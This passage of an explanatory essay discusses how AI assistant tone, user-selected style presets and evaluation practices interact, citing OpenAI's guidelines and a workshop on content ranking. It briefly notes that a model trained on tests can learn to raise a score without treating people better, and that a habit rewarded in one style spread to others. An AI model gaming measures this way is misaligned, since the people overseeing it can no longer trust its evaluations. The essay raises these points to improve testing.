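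The company should also report results separately for different kinds of users, because an average can hide harm to a few of them, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It should keep some of the tests out of training, because once a model has learned to raise a score, that score is weaker evidence of how it treats people.

### When users choose the style

People want different things from an assistant, so a single standard for tone would suit some of them badly. OpenAI's guidelines therefore give rules different levels of authority. Context alone can change the default tone. For example, an assistant asked to speak like a realistic pirate may swear without further permission. Only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. OpenAI also says that a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite its usual policy against abuse.

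This lets people choose a sharper tone without asking for less accurate answers. An assistant should tell the coffee cart's owner that she needs to sell 44 cups a day whether its preset is sarcastic or gentle. But an assistant could mistake a user's mood for a request, for example by swearing back at someone who swore in frustration. Requiring an explicit request for antagonism would be safer than relying on context.

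In training, a developer could grade tone against the style the user selected but apply the same standards for accuracy and extra messages to all users. The developer should also run the two-sided tests under every preset, including the default, because a habit rewarded in one style can spread to the others, as happened with OpenAI's Nerdy personality.

Style settings can't replace a good default, because most people may never change them. The workshop on content ranking found that few users adjust the controls platforms give them.
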